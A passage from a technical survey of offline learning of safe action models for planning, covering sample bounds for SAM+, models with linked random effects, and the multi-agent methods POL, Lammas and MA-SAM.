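| enough observations for a narrow interval | 8\|F\|²L²/((1 − ε)⁴ε²) · ln(4\|F\|\|A\|/δ) | 101 million |

The first two factors reflect how rarely some evidence appears. The model can omit actions that occur in less than a fraction ε/(4|A|) of the traces, which reduces the success rate by at most ε/4. Every other action will very probably appear in at least a fraction ε/(8|A|) of the traces. A common action may still rarely occur while a particular literal is false. For example, the robot may nearly always turn the key while the lamp is on. Ignoring the rarest of these cases can reduce the success rate by another ε/4.

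The remaining ε/2 covers the interval widths. Each step can weaken the guarantee by up to one interval width per fluent, so L steps can weaken it by up to |F|L widths. Each width must therefore be slightly less than ε/(2|F|L). The number of observations grows with the inverse square of the width, which gives the factor |F|²L²/ε² in the last row. The logarithm comes from the union bound. Multiplying the three factors gives a constant of 2048, so the published 4096 is twice as large as this argument requires.

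The paper's definition of "ε-useful" also conflicts with its proof. The definition calls an action ε-useful if it appears in a trace with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses very small values of ε, so an action would have to occur in nearly every trace to count as useful. The arguments work only if the required probability is at least ε, which is surely the intended meaning. One line in the final proof also has |F|² and (1 − ε)², where the preceding steps and the theorem have |F|³ and (1 − ε)⁴.

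### What a bound of 10¹⁵ traces means

In the reference domain, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ traces. At one trace per second, recording them would take about 41 million years. SAM's bound for the same domain with deterministic effects is about 1,130 traces.

The bound on the number of traces grows polynomially with the numbers of actions and fluents and the length of the plans, whereas the number of states grows exponentially. Unlike the bound for SAM, it depends on plan length, because small errors in the probabilities add up from step to step. SAM+ may need far fewer than 10¹⁵ traces, since the bound gives a number that is sufficient for any distribution of problems, and the proof does not try to make that number small.

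The first two factors in the table partly overlap. If an action is rare, each of its combinations with a false literal is also rare, so a single threshold for these combinations would cover both requirements. The bound for the reference domain would then be about 4 × 10¹¹ and would grow with |A|/ε³ instead of |A|²/ε⁴.

Most of what remains comes from assuming that all ten fluents change at random and that the plan depends on every one of them at every step. Each interval must then be about 0.0004 wide. If a plan depends on one random effect, only once, a width of 0.1 may be enough, which takes about 1,660 observations. Effects that look certain also need far less data than the proof assumes. For a width of 0.001, an effect that sometimes occurs needs about 17 million observations, but one that always or never occurs needs only 7,600.

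Still, SAM+ needs more traces than SAM, which recovered the exact model from one or two traces in benchmark domains. One observation can prove that a deterministic action opens the door, but no method can determine from one or two attempts whether a lock works 60% or 90% of the time.

Juba and Stern report no experiments with SAM+, and the coffee example was calculated by hand. The closest available measurements come from Schnitzer and colleagues, who also learned a separate interval for each part of the state and planned for the worst case. In a simulated aircraft collision problem, they needed about 60,000 traces to reach the performance guarantee that a learner without this structure reached after a million. But their learner was given in advance which parts of the state influence one another, and it explored by choosing its own actions, which a safe learner cannot do.

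### Conversion to ordinary PPDDL

Most planners for random effects accept a single probability for each effect, not an interval. Juba and Stern therefore also convert the SAM+ model into ordinary PPDDL. An effect that sometimes occurs gets its observed frequency k/n, while one that always or never occurs gets the midpoint of its interval. In the reference domain, for example, an effect that never occurs in 200 chances would get a probability of 0.019.

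A single number conceals how much evidence supports it, so the conversion adds preconditions where the data are thin. If the traces contain too few uses of action a with literal ℓ false, the model requires ℓ to be true. The planner then cannot use the action in the circumstances that the demonstrators rarely encountered. The minimum number of uses depends on L′, the greatest plan length under consideration:

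| Outcome in the traces | Minimum number of uses with ℓ false |
|---|---|
| sometimes | 8\|F\|²L′²/((1 − ε)⁴ε²) · ln(4\|F\|\|A\|/δ) |
| always or never | 2\|F\|L′/(ε(1 − ε)²) · ln(2\|F\|\|A\|/δ) |

For plans of up to 100 steps in the reference domain, these minimums are about 10 billion and 188,000. An action with only 200 recorded uses would require both values of every fluent, such as has-key and ¬has-key, so the planner could never use it. A user with a realistic amount of data would therefore have to lower the thresholds and give up the formal guarantee. The coffee example does not apply these extra preconditions.

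Juba and Stern's safety theorem for the converted model states that, with probability 1 − δ, a plan's predicted success probability is at most (1 + ε) times its real one. This cannot hold for plans that have no chance of success. In the coffee example with 100 copies of each trace, the converted model gives the robot a 1% chance of acquiring a coffee by leaving the office. The real probability is zero, so the theorem's bound is also zero. The extra preconditions reduce such false probabilities but do not eliminate them. The proof assumes that a small error in a probability is also small in proportion to it, which is false for probabilities near zero. The theorem does hold with an additive bound, under which the predicted success probability exceeds the real one by at most ε.

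That is enough for the final theorem, in which a planner looks for the best policy of at most L/ε steps in the converted model. With enough traces, this policy reaches the goal with probability at least p − 3ε, where p is the demonstrators' success rate. One ε covers demonstrations longer than L/ε steps, which occur with probability at most ε because the average length is L. Another covers good policies that the model does not allow or whose success probability it underestimates, and the third covers policies whose success probability it overestimates. If the demonstrators succeed 80% of the time and ε is 0.1, the policy is guaranteed to succeed at least 50% of the time.

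The theorem gives the same number of traces as for the interval model, which appears to be too few. Plans may now be 1/ε times as long, so the intervals have to be narrower by the same factor, which takes about 1/ε² times as much data. In the reference domain, the requirement would rise from about 10¹⁵ to about 10¹⁷ traces.

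## Random effects that occur together

When a gripper tries to pick up a block from a table, it usually either gets the block or misses it. If it succeeds, three facts change together: the gripper holds the block, the gripper is no longer empty, and the block is no longer on the table. If it misses, nothing changes. SAM+ cannot describe this action, because its independence assumption makes the three changes separate random events.

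Suppose the gripper succeeds 80% of the time. Each of the three facts then changes in 80% of attempts, and SAM+ can estimate these frequencies correctly. The error comes from multiplying them:

| Outcome | Real probability | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| all three facts change | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| exactly two change | 0 | 0.384 |
| exactly one changes | 0 | 0.096 |
| nothing changes | 0.2 | 0.008 |

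The independent model assigns a total probability of 0.48 to outcomes that never happen, such as the gripper holding the block while the block is still on the table. This probability grows with the number of linked facts, reaching 0.89 with ten.

Linked effects are common. Some actions succeed or fail as a whole. In other cases, an agent sometimes performs one action in place of another. For example, a robot that tries to turn left but turns right produces all the effects of turning right. Effects can also exclude one another, as when a die lands on exactly one of its six faces.

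### Errors in both directions

If a goal requires all three changes, the independent model underestimates the probability of success as 0.512 instead of 0.8. SAM+ guarantees an even lower probability because it uses the lower end of each interval. After 160 successes in 200 attempts, each interval in the reference domain runs from 0.656 to 0.944, so the guaranteed probability of all three changes is 0.656³, or about 0.28. The planner may therefore miss good policies, but those it finds will perform at least as well as guaranteed.

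For other goals, SAM+ can guarantee a probability of success that is too high. Suppose the gripper can lift the block only by squeezing hard enough to scratch it, and the goal is to hold an unscratched block. No attempt can achieve this, but the independent model gives each attempt a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and SAM+ guarantees at least 0.656 × 0.056, or nearly 4%. Both intervals contain the true value of 0.8, so the estimates themselves are correct. More traces narrow the intervals and raise the false guarantee towards 16%. The SAM+ safety theorem assumes independence, so it does not cover this case, but a user could not detect the problem from the model's intervals.

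A planner could keep the intervals and drop the assumption by planning for the worst possible dependence between the effects. If three effects each occur with probability q, all three occur together with probability at least 3q − 2. For q = 0.8 this bound is only 0.4, even with unlimited data, and for the lower ends of the intervals above it is zero. To get a better bound, a learner has to use data on which changes happened in the same transition.

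### A few effect sets of any size

PPDDL already has a notation for linked effects. As Juba and Stern define it, an action's effects are a list of pairs ⟨e, p⟩, where e is a set of literals that the action makes true together and p is the probability of that set. For the gripper, the list is

⟨{holding, ¬hand-empty, ¬on-table}, 0.8⟩, ⟨∅, 0.2⟩.

The empty set ∅ stands for a failed attempt. Without restrictions, such a list could contain a separate entry for every combination of literals, so SAM+ adds the independence assumption.

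Deng and Juba instead assume that each action has only a few possible effect sets, though each set can contain any number of literals. The number of sets with positive probability is called the support size, written r here. Picking up a block, which either succeeds or fails, has r = 2 regardless of how many facts success changes. Juba and Stern had earlier suggested merging linked fluents into one fluent with several values. This works only for small groups, because ten true-or-false fluents have 1,024 combinations of values, and it requires knowing in advance which fluents are linked.

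Like the rest of the SAM family, the algorithm learns offline from recorded traces. Its safety guarantee is that the learned model permits an action only in states where it describes the dynamics accurately. By contrast, when evidence for an action is weak, SAM+'s interval model may still permit the action but gives its effects wide intervals, and the planner must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

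When effects are random, a definition of accuracy has to allow for some error, because no finite number of attempts reveals a probability exactly. A standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the predicted and real distributions of the next state are never more than γ apart, the predicted success probability of a policy with L steps is off by at most Lγ. To limit the error to 0.1 over ten steps, γ must be 0.01. For the gripper, once the two effect sets are known, only the success rate has to be this precise. By the formula for the SAM+ intervals, that takes about 41,000 attempts in the reference domain. If the three effects were independent, the same argument would require estimating each effect's probability to within about a third of that margin, which takes about nine times as many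 observations.

The completeness guarantee resembles SAM's. If the recorded runs achieve goals from some distribution of problems, with high probability the learned model contains plans that achieve goals from the same distribution.

Deng and Juba prove that the running time and the number of traces are polynomial when r is bounded by a constant. This allows the exponent to depend on r, so a running time proportional to |F|^r, for example, would qualify. With ten fluents, |F|^r is 100 for r = 2 but 10 billion for r = 10, so a theorem of this kind is mainly useful for actions with very few outcomes.

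In the 2023 workshop version, Deng and Juba wrote that the model class captures "the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning". This became the more modest "many benchmark domains" in the 2026 conference version. Both abstracts include the same kinds of guarantee and no mention of experiments.

### Effects that a trace cannot show

If a literal is already true before an action, the trace does not reveal whether the action would have made it true. An effect set e is therefore compatible with a transition from s to s′ whenever it contains every literal that changed and no literal that is false afterwards:

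s′ \ s ⊆ e ⊆ s′.

In a domain with ten fluents, a transition with one visible change is compatible with 512 effect sets, and a transition with no change is compatible with 1,024.

A deterministic action has the same effects in every transition, so SAM can stay safe by keeping any unseen effect as a precondition. With random effects, two transitions may come from different effect sets, so keeping preconditions this way is no longer enough to ensure safety.

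A button with two possible outcomes illustrates the problem. When the robot presses it, the door opens and the lamp comes on together with probability 0.8. Otherwise, nothing happens. The traces contain two groups of recordings:

| State before pressing | Uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| door open, lamp off | 200 | lamp came on 160 times |
| door closed, lamp on | 200 | door opened 160 times |

In a new problem, the door is closed, the lamp is off, and the goal is to have the door open and the lamp on. SAM's Rule 1 removes both values of both fluents from the preconditions, because each value was false in one of the groups. The action would therefore be available in the new state. If it were deterministic, this would be harmless, since the first group would prove that pressing the button turns on the lamp and the second that it opens the door. With random effects, the traces do not show how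 often the two happen together. All of the following models predict the 80% success rate in both groups:

| Model | Both change | Only the door opens | Only the lamp comes on | Neither changes | Effect sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linked | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| independent | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4 |
| never fails completely | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

More recordings of the same two kinds would never distinguish between these models. If all three remained possible, a learner that permits actions only where its predictions are accurate would have to forbid pressing the button when the door is closed and the lamp is off. It would therefore require the clause "the door is open or the lamp is on". An ordinary list of preconditions cannot express this clause exactly and would have to be stricter, for instance by always requiring the door to be open.

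### How a short list settles the question

If the learner knows that the button has at most two effect sets, it can rule out the last two models without seeing the button used in the new state. If the two sets have probabilities p and 1 − p, a literal that occurs in only one of them has a frequency of p or 1 − p, and a literal that occurs in both has a frequency of 1. The door and the lamp both have a frequency of 0.8, so they must belong to the same set. If the lamp had instead come on 20% of the time, the door and the lamp would belong to different sets and would never change together.

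This inference fails when p is exactly one half, because both frequencies would be 0.5 whether the door and the lamp share a set or each has its own. The goal would be achievable half the time in the first case and never in the second. A single use of the button with the door closed and the lamp off would distinguish the two cases. In the first, both facts change or neither does, and in the second, exactly one changes. When p is close to one half, the inference is possible but needs many observations. Telling 0.51 from 0.49 with the SAM+ intervals takes about 41,000 observations of each effect.

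With three effect sets allowed, the third model in the table is possible again, and the learner needs to see the door closed and the lamp off together. In general, it needs recordings in which every literal in a group is false before the action, so that it can estimate how often the action makes the whole group true. The exact values of these probabilities for every group of up to d = ⌊log₂ r⌋ + 1 literals determine all r effect sets and their probabilities. This is because two different distributions that agree on all these groups must give different probabilities to at least 2^(d+1) effect sets, which is more than 2r, and two lists of r sets can differ on at most 2r.

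Pairs of literals are therefore enough for two or three effect sets, and triples for up to seven. A domain with 100 fluents has about 1.3 million triples of literals from different fluents, compared with about 10³⁰ states. The number of such combinations grows polynomially with the number of fluents if r is fixed, as in the condition on Deng and Juba's theorem. This count covers only the evidence that would be sufficient. A learner with limited data must also allow for errors in the estimated frequencies and work out the effect sets from them.

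Traces may also lack some groups entirely. If the demonstrators never pressed the button with the door closed and the lamp off, no learner can estimate that pair directly. An approximately complete model can leave out such states when they are rare in the demonstrations.

### Which actions each model can express

Neither model class contains the other. The following examples show where they differ:

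| Action | Independent effects | Effect sets needed |
|---|---|---|
| a gripper picks up a block or misses | no | 2 |
| a die lands on one of six faces | no | 6 |
| turning a key may open the door and, separately, may snap the key | yes | 4 |
| a power surge may switch off each of ten lamps separately | yes | 1,024 |
| pushing a pile of blocks makes it collapse | no | very many |

An action with k independent uncertain effects has 2^k possible effect sets. SAM+ needs only k probabilities, but a learner that lists effect sets soon reaches the limit on r. The two approaches agree on deterministic actions and on actions with a single uncertain effect, such as opening a lock that sometimes sticks.

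SAM+ can also represent a switch that reverses the state of a lamp. It separately estimates the probability that the lamp turns on when it was off and the probability that it turns off when it was on, and both can be 1. A fixed effect set can turn the lamp on, turn it off or leave it unchanged, but it cannot reverse the lamp's current state. To represent the switch, effect sets need either conditional effects or two versions of the action, one for each state of the lamp.

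SAM+ assumes one probability for each effect, and Deng and Juba's model has one distribution over effect sets for each action, so both have trouble with actions whose success rate depends on the circumstances. A gripper might pick up dry blocks 90% of the time and wet ones only 50% of the time. If the designer knows that wetness matters, splitting the action into pick-up-dry and pick-up-wet solves the problem. Otherwise, a learner would average the two rates according to how often each kind of block appears in the traces, and its prediction would be wrong for both kinds. The collapsing pile is a harder problem, because the blocks can land in a huge number of arrangements and their positions depend on one another.

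### Learning probabilistic rules without a safety guarantee

The idea that an action has a few distinct outcomes, each with its own set of changes, predates the work on safe learning. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007) developed a language of probabilistic planning rules and a method for learning them from experience. Each rule specifies when it applies and lists possible outcomes with their probabilities. An action can have several rules, so the wet and dry blocks could have different success rates. The rules are relational, so they apply to new objects, as lifted actions do.

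The learner searches for rules that make the recorded transitions likely and penalises complicated rules to avoid fitting chance events. Pasula and colleagues tested it in simple planning domains and in a simulated three-dimensional blocks world with realistic physics, where agents using it modelled the effects of their actions well.

The penalty helps with prediction but removes the basis for a safety guarantee. If a gripper breaks a block once in a thousand attempts, adding "the block breaks" as a separate outcome makes the rule longer and explains only one more transition. The learner may therefore leave it out, and a planner would then treat the action as harmless to the block. The penalty can also favour a rule with too few conditions, which then applies in situations the traces never covered. SAM and its successors instead withhold an action wherever the evidence is missing.

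Several more recent systems learn models with random effects for purposes that do not fit the offline setting. For example, *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) deals with environments whose rules change over time. Its agent keeps a PPDDL-style relational model and uses its uncertainty about that model to decide what to try next. The agent takes some actions only to improve the model, so that it can adapt to later changes and new tasks. In experiments, the method far outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods, including ones that learn a model.

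An agent that cannot risk a failed action cannot explore in this way. Changes in the rules also undermine every guarantee based on old traces. If someone replaces the gripper with a weaker one, the old recordings may overstate the new gripper's success rate, and more recordings from the old gripper would only make a learner more confident in the wrong number.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) combines exploration with formal safety in systems with continuous dynamics, such as robots. The method aims to keep the system within a predefined safe region during both training and use. It starts with a set of controls already known to be safe and gradually enlarges it, using confidence bounds to identify further controls that are safe to try. This works because the dynamics are smooth, so similar controls lead to similar results. After training,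 a user can check whether a given control is safe.

Symbolic actions generally lack this smoothness. An observer who has watched a robot turn a key many times knows nothing about what happens when it presses a nearby button, and changing one fluent can make an action impossible. The safe region also has to be specified beforehand, whereas a safe action model only has to make correct predictions, which a planner can use to check any region the user cares about.

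*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (2026) presents NSPIN, a system that combines language processing with symbolic learning to produce a PPDDL model from written accounts of patients' care. NSPIN learns preconditions that limit which medical action can come next, along with the observations each action may produce and their probabilities. Most learners of probabilistic models take structured records of transitions as input, which hospitals rarely have, so a method that can use ordinary text can learn from much more data.

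A safety proof like SAM's would be difficult to apply to these accounts. A doctor may not mention that a patient had no fever before a treatment, which masks a value, and a system that reads the text may misinterpret what the doctor did mention, which adds noise. Even if the system read the text perfectly, the treatment's effects would remain uncertain. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it, but SAM and SAM+ attribute every change between two states to the recorded action.

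## Several agents acting one at a time

Many planning problems involve a team of agents. To deliver a package, for example, a hoist may have to load a truck before the truck can drive off, and one central program may have to plan for both. That program does not always have a model of what each agent can do. A team put together for a single mission may include machines from different makers whose interfaces do not share an action model.

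Mordoch, Portnoy and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Black-Box Agents by Learning Action Models*. The planner belongs to one of the agents and has an action model for that agent only. It has the names and parameters of the other agents' actions from recorded traces, but not their preconditions or effects. As in the single-agent case, a failed plan is too harmful for the team to learn by trial and error.

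As SAM requires, the traces record every fluent and actions have deterministic effects. The traces also record which agent performed each action, and only one agent acts in each step.

### MA-STRIPS and MA-PDDL

*From One to Many* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2008) introduced MA-STRIPS, a multi-agent version of the basic planning language STRIPS. A problem is a tuple ⟨P, k, {Aᵢ}, I, G⟩, where P is a set of facts, k is the number of agents, Aᵢ is the set of actions for agent i, I is the start state and G is the shared goal. A plan is a sequence of actions, each belonging to one of the agents. A problem with k = 1 is an ordinary planning problem.

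*Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, a 2017 survey by Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, reports that MA-STRIPS has become the most widely adopted formalism for cooperative planning. In one of its examples, two transport agencies each serve one area, and a factory in the second area needs a package of raw materials from the first. The first agency's truck takes the package to a storage facility on the border, the second agency's truck brings it to the factory, and the factory makes the product. None of the three agents, the two agencies and the factory, could achieve the goal alone.

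MA-STRIPS distinguishes private facts from public ones. The first truck's position is private because only that truck's actions depend on it or change it. The package's position is public because both trucks can change it.

MA-PDDL is the parameterised form of MA-STRIPS, as PDDL is of STRIPS. It was the input language of CoDMAP, a 2015 planning competition. A user can describe the whole team in one specification or write a separate one for each agent, with its private facts marked.

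Brafman and Domshlak point out that pooling all the agents' actions turns an MA-STRIPS problem into a single-agent problem. However, the pooled problem hides the division into agents, which a planner could exploit. In their algorithm, the extra computation needed to plan for a team grows exponentially with how closely the agents depend on one another and how often each must coordinate, but only polynomially with the number of agents.

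### POL: one "super" agent

Mordoch and colleagues apply the same pooling to learning. Their method, Planning using Offline Learning (POL), has three phases:

1. **Compile.** POL rewrites the team's traces as traces of a single "super" agent that can perform every recorded action. The name of the agent that acted becomes a parameter of the action.
2. **Learn.** A single-agent algorithm such as SAM learns an action model from the rewritten traces.
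3. **Plan.** A single-agent planner solves the new problem with this model. The agent parameter in each step of the plan shows who has to carry it out.

For two trucks that pass a package along, the first phase gives:

| Recorded step | Action of the super agent |
|---|---|
| truck-1 performs load(package, depot) | load(truck-1, package, depot) |
| truck-1 performs drive(depot, storage) | drive(truck-1, depot, storage) |
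| truck-1 performs unload(package, storage) | unload(truck-1, package, storage) |
| truck-2 performs load(package, storage) | load(truck-2, package, storage) |

SAM now has two examples of the lifted action load(?truck, ?package, ?place). If truck-1 had a full tank when it loaded the package and truck-2 did not, SAM learns that neither truck needs a full tank for loading.

This sharing is sound only if the action works the same way for both trucks. Suppose truck-1 needs a ramp for loading, but truck-2 has its own lift. Once truck-2 loads a package where there is no ramp, SAM deletes the ramp from the preconditions for both trucks, and a later plan may send truck-1 somewhere it cannot load. Mordoch and colleagues state in a footnote that the agents' actions must be known to be the same. Otherwise, the planner treats them as separate actions, which is safe but requires more data.

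### Why the plans remain safe

SAM's rules compare the states before and after an action, regardless of which agent acted. If only truck-2 acts in a step, its action must have caused every change in that step. A team that takes turns is therefore equivalent, for SAM, to one agent with all the team's actions, and the original safety proof applies unchanged.

Mordoch and colleagues state the result more generally. If the learner returns a safe model and the planner returns only plans valid in that model, every plan from POL works in the real domain. Other learners, including FAMA, also fit into POL but do not provide this guarantee.

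The argument requires the trace to record every action and which agent took it. If a hoist moved a package while a truck was driving, and the trace omitted the hoist's action, SAM would learn that driving moves packages.

The traces must also include the agents' private facts. Mordoch and colleagues mention privacy as one reason agents might not share their models, but POL has to observe those agents' complete states and then reconstructs the models, so it is better suited to agents that cannot share their models than to agents that refuse to.

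### How many traces a team needs

SAM's bound on the number of traces also applies here, with the actions of all the agents counted together. Mordoch and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows only linearly with the number of agents. With the reference domain's ten fluents, one agent with five actions needs about 1,130 traces, while four agents, each with its own five actions, need about 4,420.

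The growth can be slower or faster than this. If all the agents share the same lifted actions, an additional agent adds nothing to the bound. But if each of the four agents also adds ten fluents of its own, there are 20 actions and 40 fluents, and the bound rises to about 17,600. It rises because the learner must rule out preconditions that span agents, such as one truck's engine having to be warm before another truck can load. Lifting avoids most of this increase because a lifted action can involve only facts about the objects among its parameters.

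If an agent never acts in the traces, the planner cannot use that agent. With no traces, POL could plan only with the planning agent's own actions.

### POL in experiments

Mordoch and colleagues tested POL on ten domains from the CoDMAP competition, each with 20 problems. In each domain, they trained on solutions to 16 problems and tested on the other four, repeating this five times so that each problem was tested once. In a few cases in two domains, the planner that produced the training traces could not solve all 16 problems.

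FAMA produced models in only four domains before running out of time or memory. The next table compares it with SAM in those domains. The values are rounded averages over the five repetitions, using the number of traces that gave each learner its best result.

| Domain | Traces, SAM | Traces, FAMA | Real preconditions found, SAM | Real preconditions found, FAMA | Solved (of 4), SAM | Solved (of 4), FAMA |
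|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Driverlog | 10 | 3 | 100% | 70% | 4 | 0 |
| Logistics | 1 | 2 | 100% | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Zenotravel | 3 | 1 | 100% | 70% | 4 | 0 |

In Driverlog and Zenotravel, the planner did find plans with FAMA's models, but the agents could not have carried them out. The comparison favours SAM in one respect, because FAMA was designed for traces with missing states and these traces were complete.

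Across all ten domains, POL with SAM solved nearly every test problem. The average number of transitions it needed to reach its best results ranged from 38 in Blocks to 367 in Taxi. (For Depot, the paper reports that fewer than 100 transitions were enough, but its table gives an average of 201.) The few failures occurred in Depot, where one problem was too hard for the planner even with the real action model, and in Satellite, where the training traces sometimes lacked an action that the test required.

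An incomplete model could still be useful. In Woodworking, SAM learned only seven of the actions, but these were enough to solve every test problem.

Taxi was the only domain in which SAM needed all 16 training traces. Mordoch and colleagues explain that some agents did not appear until the learner had the entire training set. This may have mattered so much because, as they remark in their 2026 paper, the action names include the identities of taxis and passengers, as in enter_p1, so a learner cannot transfer what it learns about one passenger to another.

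Mordoch and colleagues believe their experiments also gave the first evidence that E-SAM, the version of SAM for actions in which one object fills two parameters, has a practical advantage. SAM has to discard transitions with such actions. In the Elevators domain, where these transitions occur, E-SAM needed fewer than half as many transitions as SAM on average.

### Lammas: learning from who helps whom

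Zhuo, Muñoz-Avila and Yang, who developed the earlier system Lammas, argued against pooling in *Learning Action Models for Multi-Agent Planning* (2011). They considered an "oracle agent" that performs all the agents' actions, essentially POL's super agent, but objected that this ignores how the agents interact and may therefore lead to more errors in the learned model.

SAM and Lammas disagree because they are designed for different data. SAM learns from traces that include every state, so when a truck arrives at the airport, the trace shows its new position directly. Lammas is meant for traces in which most states are missing. If a truck drives to the airport and a hoist then unloads it there, the order of the two actions is evidence that driving put the truck at the airport, even if no recorded state shows it.

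Lammas extends ARMS, which Yang, Wu and Jiang (2007), in *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*, developed for single agents. Two of the three types of weighted constraint in Lammas come from ARMS:

- **Correctness constraints** require that every precondition in a recorded plan was true at the start or made true by an earlier action, and that no action in between made it false.
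- **Action constraints** express rules of STRIPS, for instance that an action does not add one of its own preconditions. They also treat facts that frequently hold before an action as likely preconditions, and facts that frequently hold afterwards as likely effects.

The new type, agent constraints, comes from an interaction graph. Brafman and Domshlak had already used such a graph, in which an arrow leads from one agent to another if an action of the first can change a fact that an action of the second requires. They could read the arrows off a known action model. Lammas has to estimate them from the traces:

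1. For each action, list the facts that could be preconditions or effects, judging only by the action's parameters.
2. Find each place in a trace where one agent's run of actions ends and another agent's begins.
3. Compare each action in the first run with each action in the second. If they involve the same objects and could share a fact about them, draw an arrow from the first agent to the second, labelled with the two actions and the shared facts. If the arrow already exists, add one to its weight.
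4. Turn each arrow into constraints which state that the first action makes the shared facts true and the second requires them.

For example, the truck's step drive(truck1, loc1, airport1, city1) and the hoist's step unload(hoist1, pkg1, truck1, airport1) both involve truck1 and airport1, so the fact they may share is that the truck is at the airport. The resulting constraint is correct.

But the procedure can also produce false constraints. In the same trace, the hoist moves from loc1 to airport1 after the truck drives there. The two actions share both places and the city, so Lammas adds a constraint that the airport being in the city is an effect of driving. The action constraints should usually outweigh this one, because the airport was already in the city before the truck set off.

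### What Lammas does not guarantee

Zhuo and colleagues compared Lammas with ARMS in three domains, giving the algorithms only one state in five and a fifth of the facts in each of those states. Lammas generally had a lower error rate, which is the share of wrong entries among all the possible preconditions and effects of an action. Its advantage was smaller in the rovers domain, where the agents interact less.

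They also varied the weight of the agent constraints. Including them at the standard weight reduced the error rate from 12.4% to 6.2% in logistics, from 16.4% to 7.9% in openstacks (a manufacturing domain) and from 16.1% to 13.0% in rovers. When the agent constraints overrode everything else, the error rate in logistics rose to 15.5%, higher than without them.

These results support the idea that interactions between agents contain useful evidence, but they do not show that the learned models are safe. The logistics domain has seven actions with roughly 90 possible entries in total, so even the 6.2% error rate means five or six mistakes. The error rate counts an unnecessary precondition and a missing one equally, although Zhuo and colleagues note that only the missing one can lead to incorrect plans. They did not measure how often plans made with the learned models failed.

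More traces do not solve this problem, because Lammas may violate a constraint to satisfy others of greater total weight. Even a model that satisfied every constraint would be only one of the models that fit the traces.

### Two actions and one new fact

Both POL and Lammas need the order in which the actions occurred. Suppose one robot turns the key while another presses a button next to the door. The door is closed before this step and open after it.

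SAM's Rule 3 would attribute the change to the action, but here either of two actions could have caused it. POL could write the two actions one after the other in the super agent's trace, but it would have to guess the state between them. If it guessed that turning the key had opened the door when the button had, SAM would learn an unsafe model. POL could instead skip every step in which two agents act, which would preserve safety but waste data. If the robots always performed these two actions together, SAM would never learn either.

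Lammas draws its arrows from an agent that acts to the agent that acts next, so it cannot draw one between agents that act simultaneously, as the 2026 paper by Mordoch and colleagues points out. The paper also notes that actions need not be exactly simultaneous to cause this difficulty. If a monitoring system records the state only at fixed intervals, any two actions within an interval appear simultaneous. The robot with the key might have finished before the other robot reached the button, but the trace would show only that at least one of them had opened the door.

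## MA-SAM: attributing the effects of simultaneous actions

Multi-Agent Safe Action Model learning (MA-SAM), which Mordoch and colleagues published in May 2026, learns from steps in which several agents act at once. When the cause of a change is unclear, as with the robots that use the key and the button, MA-SAM records the ambiguity as a logical clause and uses the rest of the traces to resolve it. Its models are as safe as SAM's, but MA-SAM has two weaknesses that SAM does not. It may never learn to use an action that appears in every trace, and additional traces can remove an action from its model.

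### Joint actions

A joint action lists what each agent does in one step. For k agents it has k entries, and each entry is either one of the corresponding agent's actions or NO-OP, which means the agent does nothing. A trace now alternates between states and joint actions.

MA-SAM keeps SAM's assumptions, including complete states, deterministic effects and injective binding. As in POL, the traces must also record which agent performed each action. Mordoch and colleagues consider this realistic for web applications, whose logs record which user made each request but not what the request requires or changes.

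When agents act simultaneously, the preconditions of their joint action are the union of the individual actions' preconditions, and its effects are the union of their effects. *A Single-Agent Approach to Multiagent Planning*, by Crosby, Jonsson and Rovatsos, points out that such a union can contain contradictions. A joint action is well-defined if all its preconditions can be true together and all its effects can be true together. Mordoch and colleagues also assume that every joint action in the traces is well-defined and that no agent's action has an effect that contradicts a precondition of another agent's action.

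The extra condition is needed for cases like one Crosby and colleagues mention, in which two trucks load the same package in the same step. Suppose loading removes a package from the depot and puts it in the truck. The two sets of effects do not contradict each other, so a well-defined joint action could leave the package in both trucks. But each truck's action requires the package to be at the depot, and the other truck's action removes it, so the extra condition rules out this joint action.

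Every part of a joint action must also be applicable in the state before it. This may not hold in traces that a monitoring system records at fixed intervals. If one robot opens a door and another enters through it within the same interval, the door is still closed in the state recorded before both actions. MA-SAM would learn that a robot can enter through a closed door, and its model would be unsafe. Treating all the actions in an interval as one joint action is harmless only if none of them enables or undoes another.

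### Which actions could have caused a change

The running example in the 2026 paper is an online shop with three customers. In one step, customer 1 buys item 1, customer 2 rates item 2 and customer 3 browses item 1. Three facts become true:

| New fact | Objects in the fact | Actions that could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| item 1 is in customer 1's cart | customer 1, item 1 | buying |
| customer 2 has rated item 2 | customer 2, item 2 | rating |
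| someone has browsed item 1 | item 1 | buying, browsing |

The last column uses relevance. An action is relevant to a literal if the action's parameters include every object in the literal. A lifted action can only change facts about its own parameters, so only a relevant action can have changed the literal. Customer 3's browsing does not involve customer 1, so it cannot have filled customer 1's cart.

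The third fact remains ambiguous. A person would attribute it to the browsing, but a shop's software might also mark an item as browsed when someone buys it. The ambiguity arises because the fluent item-browsed includes only the item. If it also included the customer who had browsed, only customer 3's action would be relevant. The designer's choice of fluents therefore affects how much MA-SAM can learn from a simultaneous step.

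### Three rules for joint actions

MA-SAM applies SAM's three rules to every relevant action in a joint action:

- **Rule 1, not a precondition.** If a literal was false before the joint action, it is not a precondition of any relevant action.
- **Rule 2, not an effect.** If a literal is false after the joint action, it is not an effect of any relevant action.
- **Rule 3, someone's effect.** If a literal was false before and is true after, it is an effect of at least one relevant action.

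The first two rules are as strong as in SAM. If three agents act and a literal was false beforehand, it cannot be a precondition of any of their actions. Rule 2 assumes that simultaneous effects never contradict each other. If one robot could open a door while another closed it, we could learn nothing from the door's final position about the action whose effect was lost.

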